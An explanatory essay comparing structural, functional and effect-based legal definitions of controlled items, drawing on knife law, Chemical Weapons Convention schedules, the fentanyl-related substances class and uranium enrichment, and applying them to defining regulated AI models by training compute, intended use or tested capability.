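# Defining controlled items by structure, function or effect, and the AI equivalents

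## Three ways to define what a rule controls

Many laws and treaties restrict a class of items, such as toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs, goods for export and, more recently, large AI models. Each has to define which items belong to the class, and three kinds of definition are common. A structural definition classifies an item by what it consists of or how it was built. A functional definition classifies an item by what it is for or what it can do. Purpose and ability often differ, so a drafter has to say which counts. An effect-based definition classifies an item by what it does to people or things, in tests or in actual events.

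Chemical weapons law, drug law and export control have defined controlled items by structure, function or effect for decades, with mixed results. Governments that want to restrict AI models, alone or by treaty, now face the same choice. A rule does not cover an item outside its definition, however dangerous the item is, and a developer who cannot tell in advance whether the rule applies cannot be sure of complying.

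### A knife under three rules

Suppose a legislature wants fewer stabbings and considers three rules. A length rule covers every knife with a blade over three inches. A weapon rule covers every knife that its maker designed to injure people. A wounding rule covers every knife that has injured someone. An unused eight-inch chef's knife falls under the length rule alone. A new push dagger (a knife whose handle fits inside a clenched fist) with a two-inch blade falls under the weapon rule alone. A small penknife used in a stabbing falls under the wounding rule alone.

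English law has real versions of the length rule and the weapon rule, both described in the Home Office's *Knives and offensive weapons information*. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, it is an offence to carry in public, without good reason, any article with a blade or point, except a folding pocketknife with a cutting edge of three inches or less. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an offensive weapon is any article made or adapted for causing injury, or that its carrier intends to use that way. The two tests differ in some odd cases. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons, Knife Crime Practical Guidance*, a butter knife with no cutting edge and no point is a bladed article but a screwdriver is not, though a screwdriver can be an offensive weapon if the person holding it means to hurt someone.

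England once had a version of the wounding rule. From the eleventh century until 1846, an object that had caused a person's death could become a "deodand". A coroner's jury named the object and put a value on it, and the owner forfeited that value to the Crown. Thirteenth-century coroners' rolls mention carts, boats, vats and horses. A cart became a deodand because it had caused a death, not because of its construction or purpose, so the owner of an identical cart that had killed nobody forfeited nothing.

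Killers often use knives that were not designed as weapons. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, counted 205 homicides with a knife or other sharp instrument in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, and the killer used a kitchen knife in 95 of them. The BBC's *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS* reports that, of 262 such homicides the year before, 42% involved kitchen knives, 7% machetes and 5% combat or military-style knives, with another 17% unidentified.

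The three rules also become usable at different times. A manufacturer can measure a blade before the first knife leaves the factory. The maker's purpose also exists by then, but an official has to infer it from the design or the advertising. A carrier's purpose arises later and can change within minutes. In an example from the CPS guidance, a person lawfully carries a penknife and then injures somebody with it. The penknife was not an offensive weapon while the person was only carrying it. The wounding rule becomes usable last, after at least one injury, unless tests are used instead. A laboratory could, for example, stab blocks of gelatine and rank knives by the depth of the cut.

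### Naming items or describing a class

Whichever feature a drafter picks, they must also choose whether to name items one by one or describe a class. A list of knives by brand and model is easy to apply but covers only those models. A class definition covers every item that fits it, including items nobody has made yet.

Britain's list of banned weapons falls somewhere in between, because each entry describes a small class. The list is a schedule, meaning a list annexed to a statute or treaty (here, to an order under the 1988 Act). The entry for "zombie knives", which ministers added in 2016, required a cutting edge, a serrated edge, and images or words suggesting violence. Some manufacturers and retailers then removed the images and kept selling the same or similar knives, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons)* (2024).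 A new entry, in force from September 2024, applies whether or not the knife has images. It covers a knife or machete over eight inches long with a pointed end and a plain cutting edge, if the blade also has serrations, spikes, more than two sharp points or more than one hole, according to the government's guide *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*. In April 2025 a minister asked Parliament to add ninja swords, according to Hansard (2025), the record of its debates. The description of those swords specifies even the angles at the tip.

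The two zombie-knife entries are eight years apart. A country can tolerate that gap for knives because their design changes slowly, but software changes much faster. In the United States, amending a regulation through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A list of AI models by name would fall behind with every release. Chemical weapons law faced a similar problem because chemists can vary a molecule slightly, so its drafters described whole chemical families.

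A class definition can also go out of date, particularly if it contains a number. In the 1990s American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the figure, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Rules for fast-changing technology therefore need both a class definition and somebody with the power to revise it.

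### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

No class definition fits the danger exactly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates this with a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule exists because only responsible people should drive, but age is an imperfect guide to responsibility. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers items that don't pose the danger its drafters wanted to reduce, and under-inclusive when it misses items that do. The length rule is over-inclusive because it covers a bread knife carried to a picnic, and under-inclusive because it misses the two-inch dagger.

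People complain more loudly about over-inclusion than under-inclusion. When the Home Office consulted in 2023 on banning zombie-style machetes, only 37% of respondents agreed with the proposal, and the rest worried about people who use machetes as tools. But under-inclusion may be harder to repair. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule and seems a modest step, while extending the rule to exclude bears and pigs asserts more authority. Schauer adds that this judgement depends on whether it is worse to use official power wrongly or to withhold it wrongly. The 1988 Act fits this pattern. Courts can correct over-inclusion case by case through its defence of good reason, which protects a chef carrying knives to work, but the gap that zombie-knife sellers found stayed open until ministers amended the list.

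Treaties take even longer to fix. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never "in orbit" and did not violate the treaty. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that included such missiles until 1979.

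Predictability is how reliably the people bound by a rule can tell in advance whether it covers an item. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) describes the familiar contrast between rules, which let people work out beforehand what they may do, and standards, whose exact meaning a court or agency settles afterwards. "Speed limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. For knives, a ruler is enough to check the three-inch limit. Whether the words on a zombie knife suggest violence is open to interpretation, and the CPS advises prosecutors to leave that question to the magistrates.

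Coverage is the share of dangerous items, present and future, that a definition includes. An ordinary kitchen knife fits none of the descriptions on the list of banned weapons, so the weapons on that list can account for at most 110 of the 205 sharp-instrument homicides in the year to March 2025, and probably far fewer. This is a rough measure because it counts deaths rather than knives. The length rule would have much higher coverage, but it would also include knives in nearly every kitchen in the country.

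A proxy is an easily measured feature that stands in for the danger drafters care about. Blade length is a proxy for the ability to inflict a deep wound. Lawyers have long been uneasy about using proxies. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization*, trace this unease to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of "evidentiary offences", acts the law forbids because they probably, though not always, indicate a real wrong. A more practical worry is that people can change the proxy without reducing the danger. The violent images on zombie knives were a proxy for violent use, and removing them made the knives lawful even though they were just as sharp.

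### Schuett's requirements for a definition of AI

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, turned considerations like these into a checklist for AI, and later revised the paper to take in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. A legal definition, on this account, must meet six requirements:

- It must not be over-inclusive, because regulation should be proportionate to its aim.
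- It must not be under-inclusive, because regulation should achieve its aim.
- It must be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
- It should be practicable, meaning that a court or company can apply it with little effort and with the information it usually has.
- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

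Schuett derives the list from EU and American law, so applying it to a treaty needs a separate argument, though most of the reasons behind the list would still apply.

The term "artificial intelligence" does badly on this list. The definition in the Commission's proposal, for example, would have classed almost all existing and future software as AI, according to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021). Schuett thought the proposal survived this problem because its annexes, which listed technical approaches and high-risk uses, mostly determined what it covered. He advised dropping the term and defining scope by the sources of risk: how a system is made, what it is used for, and what it can do. His examples were reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes), facial recognition, and the ability to move physical objects. The table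 shows whether he thought each approach met each requirement.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | How it is made | What it is used for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Not under-inclusive | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Precise | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Understandable | Debatable | Met | Met | Met |
| Practicable | Debatable | Met | Met | Met |
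| Flexible | Met | Unknown | Debatable | Met |

Every approach is under-inclusive. Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition shrinks the class, which reduces over-inclusion but cannot reduce under-inclusion. A drafter who wants wider coverage has to join the elements with "or".

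These judgements are Schuett's, who calls them subjective, and they predate today's general-purpose models. Some of them fit those models poorly. The good mark for precision under "what it can do" rests on abilities that a system either has or lacks, such as moving objects. But the ability to help a novice make a weapon is a matter of degree, and *Legal Considerations* judges capabilities far more difficult to measure than technical inputs. The good marks under "what it is used for" assume that a system has a particular use, which a general-purpose model does not.

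More precise rules also tend to be less flexible. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) found that specific rules give AI developers more certainty but become outdated quickly, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. They recommended starting with principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge improves.

In the terms of the knife example, "how it is made" is a structural definition, and the other two approaches are functional definitions, one by purpose and one by ability. The scheme has no category for harm done, because harm is the reason for regulating and never the test for what is covered. The table therefore has no verdicts for an effect-based definition of AI.

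### Models, training compute and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Software, not a programmer, sets these numbers during training. It feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or other data, compares the model's output with the output the developer wants, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the difference. After a great many adjustments, the developer has a trained model, stored as a set of files that often hold many billions of parameters. Anyone who obtains the files can copy them and, with suitable computers, run the model. One model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Nobody can yet tell what a model can do by inspecting its parameters, the way one can judge a knife by looking at its blade.

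Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The old supercomputer controls used a speed instead of a total. The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, and so can predict whether a rule that uses compute will apply. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review. Several laws already contain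 compute thresholds.

A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software or correcting a laboratory procedure, and score its answers against known solutions or expert judgement. A standard set of tasks is called a benchmark. The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to try to get the model's best performance. A low score can come from a weak model or a poor test, so a result is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot. Evaluators generally have to wait until training is over to run these tests. *Legal Considerations* calls accurate benchmarks for general-purpose models notoriously difficult to create.

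Each definition of a knife now has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Kind of definition | Knife | AI equivalent | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Blade over three inches | Architecture (the model's design) and training compute | Before training, from planned figures |
| Functional, by purpose | Designed as a weapon | Intended use | Once someone settles on a use |
| Functional, by ability | Sharp enough to pierce a coat | Tested capability | Usually after training |
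| Effect-based | Has wounded someone | Demonstrated harm | After the harm |

The pairs are imperfect. Training compute measures the work that went into a model, so it is closer to the hours a smith spent forging a blade than to the blade's length. It is also a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability may be weakening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques applied after initial training.

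Tested capability and demonstrated harm also overlap. Stabbing gelatine shows both what a knife can do and what it does in a laboratory, and a test in which a model breaks into a practice computer network likewise shows both. Actual harm is more informative about models than about knives, because a model exists in many identical copies and harm done by one is evidence about all of them, whereas a wound from one knife reveals little about other knives.

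## Definition by chemical structure

A chemical can be defined far more exactly than a knife. A molecule is a particular arrangement of particular atoms, and two competent laboratories analysing the same pure sample will agree on what it is. A drafter can therefore define a controlled chemical by its structure alone. Because chemists can make slight variants of a molecule, the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention and of American drug law defined whole families of molecules.

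### One formula, thousands of compounds

A drafter defines a family of chemicals by fixing the core of the molecule and letting certain positions on it vary within stated limits. Patent lawyers call this a Markush structure, after Eugene Markush, who claimed a group of dyes this way in a 1924 American patent. Treaty drafters use the method to control close copies of a poison, much as patent applicants use it to stop competitors from selling close copies of an invention.

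Esters, which give many fruits their smell, are a harmless example. Every simple ester has the same core, a carbon atom and two oxygen atoms, with a group of atoms on either side. Suppose a rule covers every ester with one of four small groups on the carbon side (methyl, ethyl, n-propyl or isopropyl) and any alkyl group of up to ten carbon atoms on the oxygen side. An alkyl group contains only carbon and hydrogen, joined by single bonds. The ester that smells of bananas fits the rule because it has a methyl group on the carbon side and a five-carbon alkyl group on the oxygen side.

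The ten-carbon range is much larger than it looks, because carbon atoms can form branched chains as well as straight ones. There is one alkyl group with one carbon atom, one with two, two with three, four with four, eight with five and 507 with ten. In total, there are 879 open-chain groups with one to ten carbons. The rule therefore covers 4 × 879 = 3,516 esters, not counting rings and mirror-image forms. With a limit of five carbons, it would cover 4 × 16 = 64. Adding a third variable position with the ten-carbon range would raise the total from 3,516 to about 3.1 million.

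### Reading entry 1.A(1)

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 carries the strictest controls and covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. According to OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, the schedules identify which chemicals are subject to the treaty's verification measures, but do not define chemical weapons. The ban rests on the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose.

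The first entry in Schedule 1, 1.A(1), reads "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates". OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the nerve agent sarin as an example, under its chemical name, O-isopropyl methylphosphonofluoridate. The table matches the name to the entry.

| Words in the entry | Meaning | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
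| phosphonofluoridates | The fixed core, built around a phosphorus atom and a fluorine atom | Has this core |
| O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) | An alkyl group joined to the core through oxygen, with up to ten carbons in a chain or ring | Isopropyl, with three carbons |
| alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr) | Another alkyl group, which must be methyl, ethyl, n-propyl or isopropyl | Methyl |

Sarin has the core, and both of its variable groups are within the limits, so it belongs to the family. Soman, the entry's other named example, also belongs. It has the same methyl group as sarin and a six-carbon group on the oxygen. Anyone who knows a compound's structure can make this check on paper, even for a compound that does not exist yet, which makes the definition more predictable than most legal definitions.

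The entry has the same two ranges as the ester rule, so it also covers at least 3,516 compounds. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals from 1997 to the end of 2023, across all three schedules. States had therefore never declared at least 1,280 of the compounds in this one entry, and probably nobody has ever made most of them.

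Registry numbers, which chemists use to identify known compounds, would be a poor substitute for the formula. OPCW reports that its scientific advisers have warned against relying on them alone, and a compound that nobody has made usually has no number. Even the formula leaves some cases in doubt, such as a version of a listed molecule with a heavier isotope in place of ordinary hydrogen, or the molecule's mirror image. In 2016 the advisers recommended treating such variants as part of the same schedule as the original.

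### The 2019 amendment

Schedule 1 stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2020. In March 2018, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. That June, Dawn Sturgess was exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury, and died. None of the schedules included the chemical. The general purpose criterion already made using it as a weapon a violation, but the routine declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to it.

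Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly because publicity might help the weapons spread. Any published structural definition risks helping weapons spread, because anyone can learn from it which structures are dangerous.

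After Salisbury, member states made two rival proposals. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad Novichok families. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reproduces their text, which allows up to ten carbons, in chains or rings, at each variable position. A month later, Russia proposed five elements. Its proposal covered the same two families much more narrowly and added a single Novichok compound, two families of unrelated chemicals called carbamates, and a fifth group.

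The final Russian text, in OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), allows only methyl or ethyl at each variable position in one of the two shared families, which gives six compounds. The American, Canadian and Dutch version of that family, counted in the same way as the esters, contains more than 100 billion compounds, nearly all of them hypothetical. Russia named only one compound from the other shared family.

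The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the joint proposal in January 2019 and voted down the Russian one in February. Kelle, in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), attributes the rejection largely to the OPCW staff's judgement that one of the five groups in the Russian proposal did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, so both proposals went to the conference of all member states. Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal in September. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

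The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and added the two broad Novichok families, the single Novichok compound and the carbamates to Schedule 1. Russia's narrow versions of the two shared families appear only as examples under the broad ones.

A single-compound entry is as predictable as a definition can be, but it covers none of the compound's relatives. A rule that named only the banana ester would miss the one that smells of pears. An entry for a broad family covers the relatives too, and its boundaries are just as clear, but it usually also includes harmless or useful compounds. This drawback is small for Schedule 1. Under the guidelines in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, states deciding whether to list a chemical there must take into account whether it has little or no peaceful use, and Costanzi and Koblentz report that the scientific advisers apparently found no such use for Novichoks.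 Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare them. Negotiators could therefore accept a family of 100 billion compounds without burdening many people.

Definitions that cover broad families can still leave out dangerous chemicals. In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. Kelle notes that the agent appeared in none of the schedules.

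### Fentanyl-related substances

American drug law applies the same technique to a group of chemicals that includes medicines. Doctors use fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, to treat severe pain. Because of this medical use, it is in Schedule II of the Controlled Substances Act. Schedule I, the strictest category, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

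In 2013 a close relative of fentanyl, acetyl fentanyl, appeared on the illegal market, and others followed. The Drug Enforcement Administration's fact sheet *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports that the agency placed 17 of these analogues in Schedule I one by one between 2015 and February 2018, and collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths while reviewing them. Each temporary listing typically took over a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), and more analogues would appear in the meantime.

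On 6 February 2018, the DEA placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I as a class for two years, defining them as substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five structural changes.

| Part of the fentanyl molecule | Change that keeps a substance in the class |
|---|---|
| Phenyl ring at the end of the phenethyl group | Any other single ring in its place, with or without attachments |
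| Phenethyl group (a two-carbon chain and the phenyl ring) | Added alkyl, alkenyl, alkoxyl, hydroxyl, halo, haloalkyl, amino or nitro groups |
| Piperidine ring (five carbons and a nitrogen) | Any of those eight kinds of group, or an ester or ether |
| Aniline ring | Any single aromatic ring (a stable ring like benzene's) in its place, with or without attachments |
| Propionyl group on the nitrogen | Another acyl group (one that attaches through a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) |

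The class of fentanyl-related substances excludes approved medicines and any substance that has its own entry in the schedules. DEA based the definition on a British one from 1986. Congress extended the order several times, then made it permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law on 16 July that year. Under the Act, the Attorney General may publish a list of known members. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that a substance that fits the definition belongs to the class whether or not it is on that list.

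GAO says the fentanyl definition could cover thousands of substances, including some that nobody has made. If anything, that figure seems low, because the definition sets no limit on the size of a replacement ring or acyl group, whereas entry 1.A(1) stops at ten carbons.

### How much of the class is dangerous

The effects of most of these substances are unknown. By March 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had evaluated 15 of them at DEA's request, and all 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. These results are weaker support for the class than they appear, because the sample was not random. DEA had picked the substances from those that forensic laboratories had already found in seized drugs, and traffickers have little reason to sell an inactive compound.

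DEA also asked HHS to evaluate the class as a whole, because DEA needed that evaluation to make the listing permanent without Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does this work for HHS, concluded that it could not make a finding for the whole class. In *The Overdose Crisis*, his testimony to Congress as an FDA official, Throckmorton (2021) gave three reasons: the class was vast, data on drug effects and on harm existed for fewer than 30 members, and some of the members studied did not activate the mu-opioid receptor, the protein through which fentanyl produces its effects.

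Another clue comes from the 31 analogues that, by GAO's count, would have fallen in the class if DEA had not already listed them by name. Five of them, about one in six, are in Schedule II because they have a medical use. One of the five is remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. These 31 were not a random sample either.

### What happened after the 2018 order

GAO also examined how often police encountered fentanyl analogues that had no schedule entry of their own. Forensic laboratories reported 7,058 encounters in 2016 and 2017 and 787 in 2018 and 2019, a drop of 89%. GAO did not conclude that the order had caused the drop, because it had only two years of data after the order and many other things could have affected the count, including drug prices, detection methods, police priorities and China's own class-wide ban, which began in May 2019.

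The drop also partly reflects how the laboratories' reports were sorted. Shortly before the order, DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so reports of them no longer counted towards the class. Adding back the 5,065 such reports from 2018 and 2019 brings the total to 5,852 and shrinks the drop from 89% to about 17%. This rough correction suggests that most of the apparent fall came from moving substances between categories. Meanwhile, reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including those with their own entries, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

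The count of new analogues is better evidence that the order worked. DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, as one would expect if traffickers had less to gain from inventing new ones. But they could still sell fentanyl itself. Federal health researchers found that in 2018 deaths involving analogues fell while deaths involving fentanyl rose. Smuggling routes also shifted. Customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in fiscal year 2018 and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The class definition may well have discouraged new analogues without doing much to reduce overdoses.

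### Certainty and its costs

Law enforcement officials value the class definition mainly for its certainty. DEA officials told GAO that they deliberately left drug effects out of it because otherwise each new substance would have to be tested before anyone could say whether it was covered. The definition also helps prosecutors, who previously relied on the Federal Analogue Act. Under that act, a jury must decide whether a substance is close enough to a scheduled drug, and different juries could reach different answers about the same substance. With the class definition, prosecutors no longer need expert witnesses to argue about how similar a substance is to fentanyl. However, they had brought only eight cases under the class provision by December 2020.

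Civil rights and criminal justice groups object to this feature because a defendant can no longer argue that a substance has no drug effect, and the penalties are heavy. Trafficking 100 grams of a mixture with any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries at least ten years in prison, and the 2025 Act expressly applies such minimum sentences to the class. Several groups also fear that the class will worsen racial disparities in sentencing. Justice Department officials thought prosecution over an inactive substance was unlikely, though they had no specific guidance on the point. One group knew of at least three people charged since 2018 over benzylfentanyl, an inactive compound. However, DEA had written the definition to exclude benzylfentanyl, so those cases are better evidence of how prosecutors applied the law than of how the definition works.

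Researchers object that Schedule I status makes substances in the class harder to study. Some might turn out to be useful painkillers or overdose treatments, but without studies nobody can show that a substance belongs outside Schedule I. DEA answers that it approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class in the first two years, and it counted 38 registered researchers in July 2025. But the approval rate leaves out people who never applied, and officials at the National Institutes of Health told GAO that getting every approval needed for Schedule I research can take more than a year. The 2025 Act eases some of these requirements. For example, a scientist who has federal health funding and an existing registration can begin work on a new substance within 30 days of notifying DEA.

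Both groups would have gained from a quick way to remove harmless members. Throckmorton described a plan that three federal agencies had agreed on. It would have placed the whole class in Schedule I but required the Justice Department to release a member within 90 days if HHS found that it had very little potential for abuse. Congress left the release requirement out of the 2025 Act, so removing a substance still requires the ordinary slow procedure or a new law. This omission seems harder to defend than the class itself, because the definition would have been almost as certain with quick removal, as every member would have stayed controlled until its release.

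### A structural definition with a number in it

Nuclear rules contain a structural definition that depends on a proportion. Uranium has several isotopes, which differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of the fuel in most power reactors, and typically around 90% of the uranium in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20% uranium-235. Its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month, compared with a year for uranium below 20%.

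The danger rises gradually with enrichment and doesn't jump at 20%, but everyone can measure enrichment and plan around that limit. Many research reactors run on fuel enriched to 19.75%, just below it. Unlike the sellers who removed the images from zombie knives, reactor operators who switch to fuel below 20% reduce the danger, because their material is harder to turn into a weapon.

The number has also lasted for decades, unlike the American supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s, because the physics of uranium-235 has not changed. A numerical threshold can last when it is based on a fixed physical property.

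### Why structure is a good but imperfect proxy

Unlike atoms of uranium-235, which all behave the same way, the members of a chemical family are only similar, so their structure is a proxy for what they do in the body. A drug or poison usually acts by attaching to a particular protein, and whether it can attach depends largely on its shape and how its electric charge is distributed. Molecules that differ by an atom or two therefore often attach to the same protein and have similar effects. Chemists call these patterns structure-activity relationships, and drug companies and traffickers both use them to design new compounds. The Schedule 1 guidelines in the OPCW annex also rely on them. States may take into account that a chemical closely resembles a listed one and "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties", so they do not have to wait for tests on every compound.

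A small change in structure sometimes has a large effect. Carfentanil, a close relative of fentanyl, is about 100 times as potent. Naloxone has a similar structure to the painkiller oxycodone, but it blocks the receptor that oxycodone activates, so medics use it to reverse overdoses. Because of exceptions like naloxone, a definition that covers a whole family of similar chemicals is over-inclusive. GAO recounts that DEA temporarily listed benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl in 1985, partly because they resembled controlled drugs, and removed both from the list a year later after finding no evidence that they had any potential for abuse.

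Molecules with very different structures can also have the same effect, so a family defined by structure is under-inclusive. The Congressional Research Service notes the criticism that the fentanyl class misses dangerous opioids chemically unrelated to fentanyl. A 2019 bill would instead have controlled every drug that activates the mu-opioid receptor, whatever its structure. Chemical weapons negotiators had the same problem with the carbamates. The carbamates lack the phosphorus core of sarin and the Novichoks, but Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these chemicals interfere with the same enzyme in the nervous system. They would have needed their own entry however many carbon atoms the negotiators had allowed in the Novichok families.

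## Definition by purpose, design and performance

Negotiators had to write a separate entry for the carbamates, but a state that used one as a weapon before 2020 would still have violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's definition is functional because its ban depends on why somebody has a toxic chemical, whatever its structure.

"Function" can refer to three facts about an item. Suppose a manufacturer designs a drone for spraying crops. Its owner may plan to spray an orchard or a crowd. Whatever either of them intends, the drone can carry 30 litres of liquid for 10 kilometres. A rule could depend on the owner's purpose, the manufacturer's purpose or the drone's performance. To apply it, an official would need to learn the owner's plans, see the manufacturer's design records or arrange a test flight.

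### The general purpose criterion

Under the general purpose criterion, in Article II of the Convention, a permitted purpose is not enough to make a toxic chemical legal. In the text that OPCW publishes, the holder must also have types and quantities consistent with that purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. The rule also covers precursors, the ingredients from which chemists make toxic chemicals. The permitted purposes are:

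- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A waterworks stores chlorine to disinfect drinking water, so its cylinders are not chemical weapons. They become chemical weapons if soldiers take them to gas a town. Chlorine is not listed in any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but its use as a weapon in Syria still violated the treaty, as Chemistry World explains.

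Holders usually know what their chemicals are for, so the rule is predictable for the people it binds, but everyone else has to infer the purpose. The condition on types and quantities helps them do this, because any claimed purpose implies a plausible amount. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of sarin, but a government could not explain 500 tonnes that way. The condition is much weaker for chlorine, because industry uses so much of it that a few missing tonnes would not stand out.

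The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar rule in Article I. States may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection and preventing disease. The clause does not mention intention, so good intentions alone would not be enough to justify what a state holds. But the treaty has no schedules and no inspectorate, so nobody routinely checks compliance. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other civilian products. Because fermenters and freeze-dryers have both civilian and weapons uses, the cover story was hard to disprove from outside.

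### Why the schedules are not the ban

The schedules in OPCW's Annex on Chemicals guide routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they do not define chemical weapons. Inspectors could not visit every plant that handles something toxic, so they need a limited list. The ban also covers unlisted chemicals, because otherwise a government could invent a poison outside the listed families and stockpile it legally.

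The unlisted Novichok in Salisbury was therefore illegal even before anybody used it. Whoever brought it there had no permitted purpose, and under Article II the agent counts as a chemical weapon with or without a device to release it.

The 2020 listing added duties that apply before anybody uses the chemical. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that a state with a facility for making the newly listed agents must describe it to the OPCW, accept inspections and declare each year's planned activities in advance. But states do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, chemists had developed the Novichoks. If Russia finished the demolition before the listing took effect in June 2020, it had nothing to declare there. The delay in amending the list did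 not weaken the ban, but it may have kept inspectors from seeing the site of most interest.

Gaps in the schedules still matter for inspection. Costanzi and Koblentz identify one more Novichok family and many carbamates that remain unlisted. A state that makes any of these chemicals has no routine duty to report it.

The treaty's definition of a production facility also covers equipment designed, built or used since 1946 to make a chemical outside the schedules, if the chemical could serve as a weapon and the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of it a year. Plants that cannot make at least a tonne a year are exempt. Inspectors can check a plant's capacity without knowing its owner's intent, because capacity is defined as the output demonstrated in test runs or, failing that, calculated from the plant's design.

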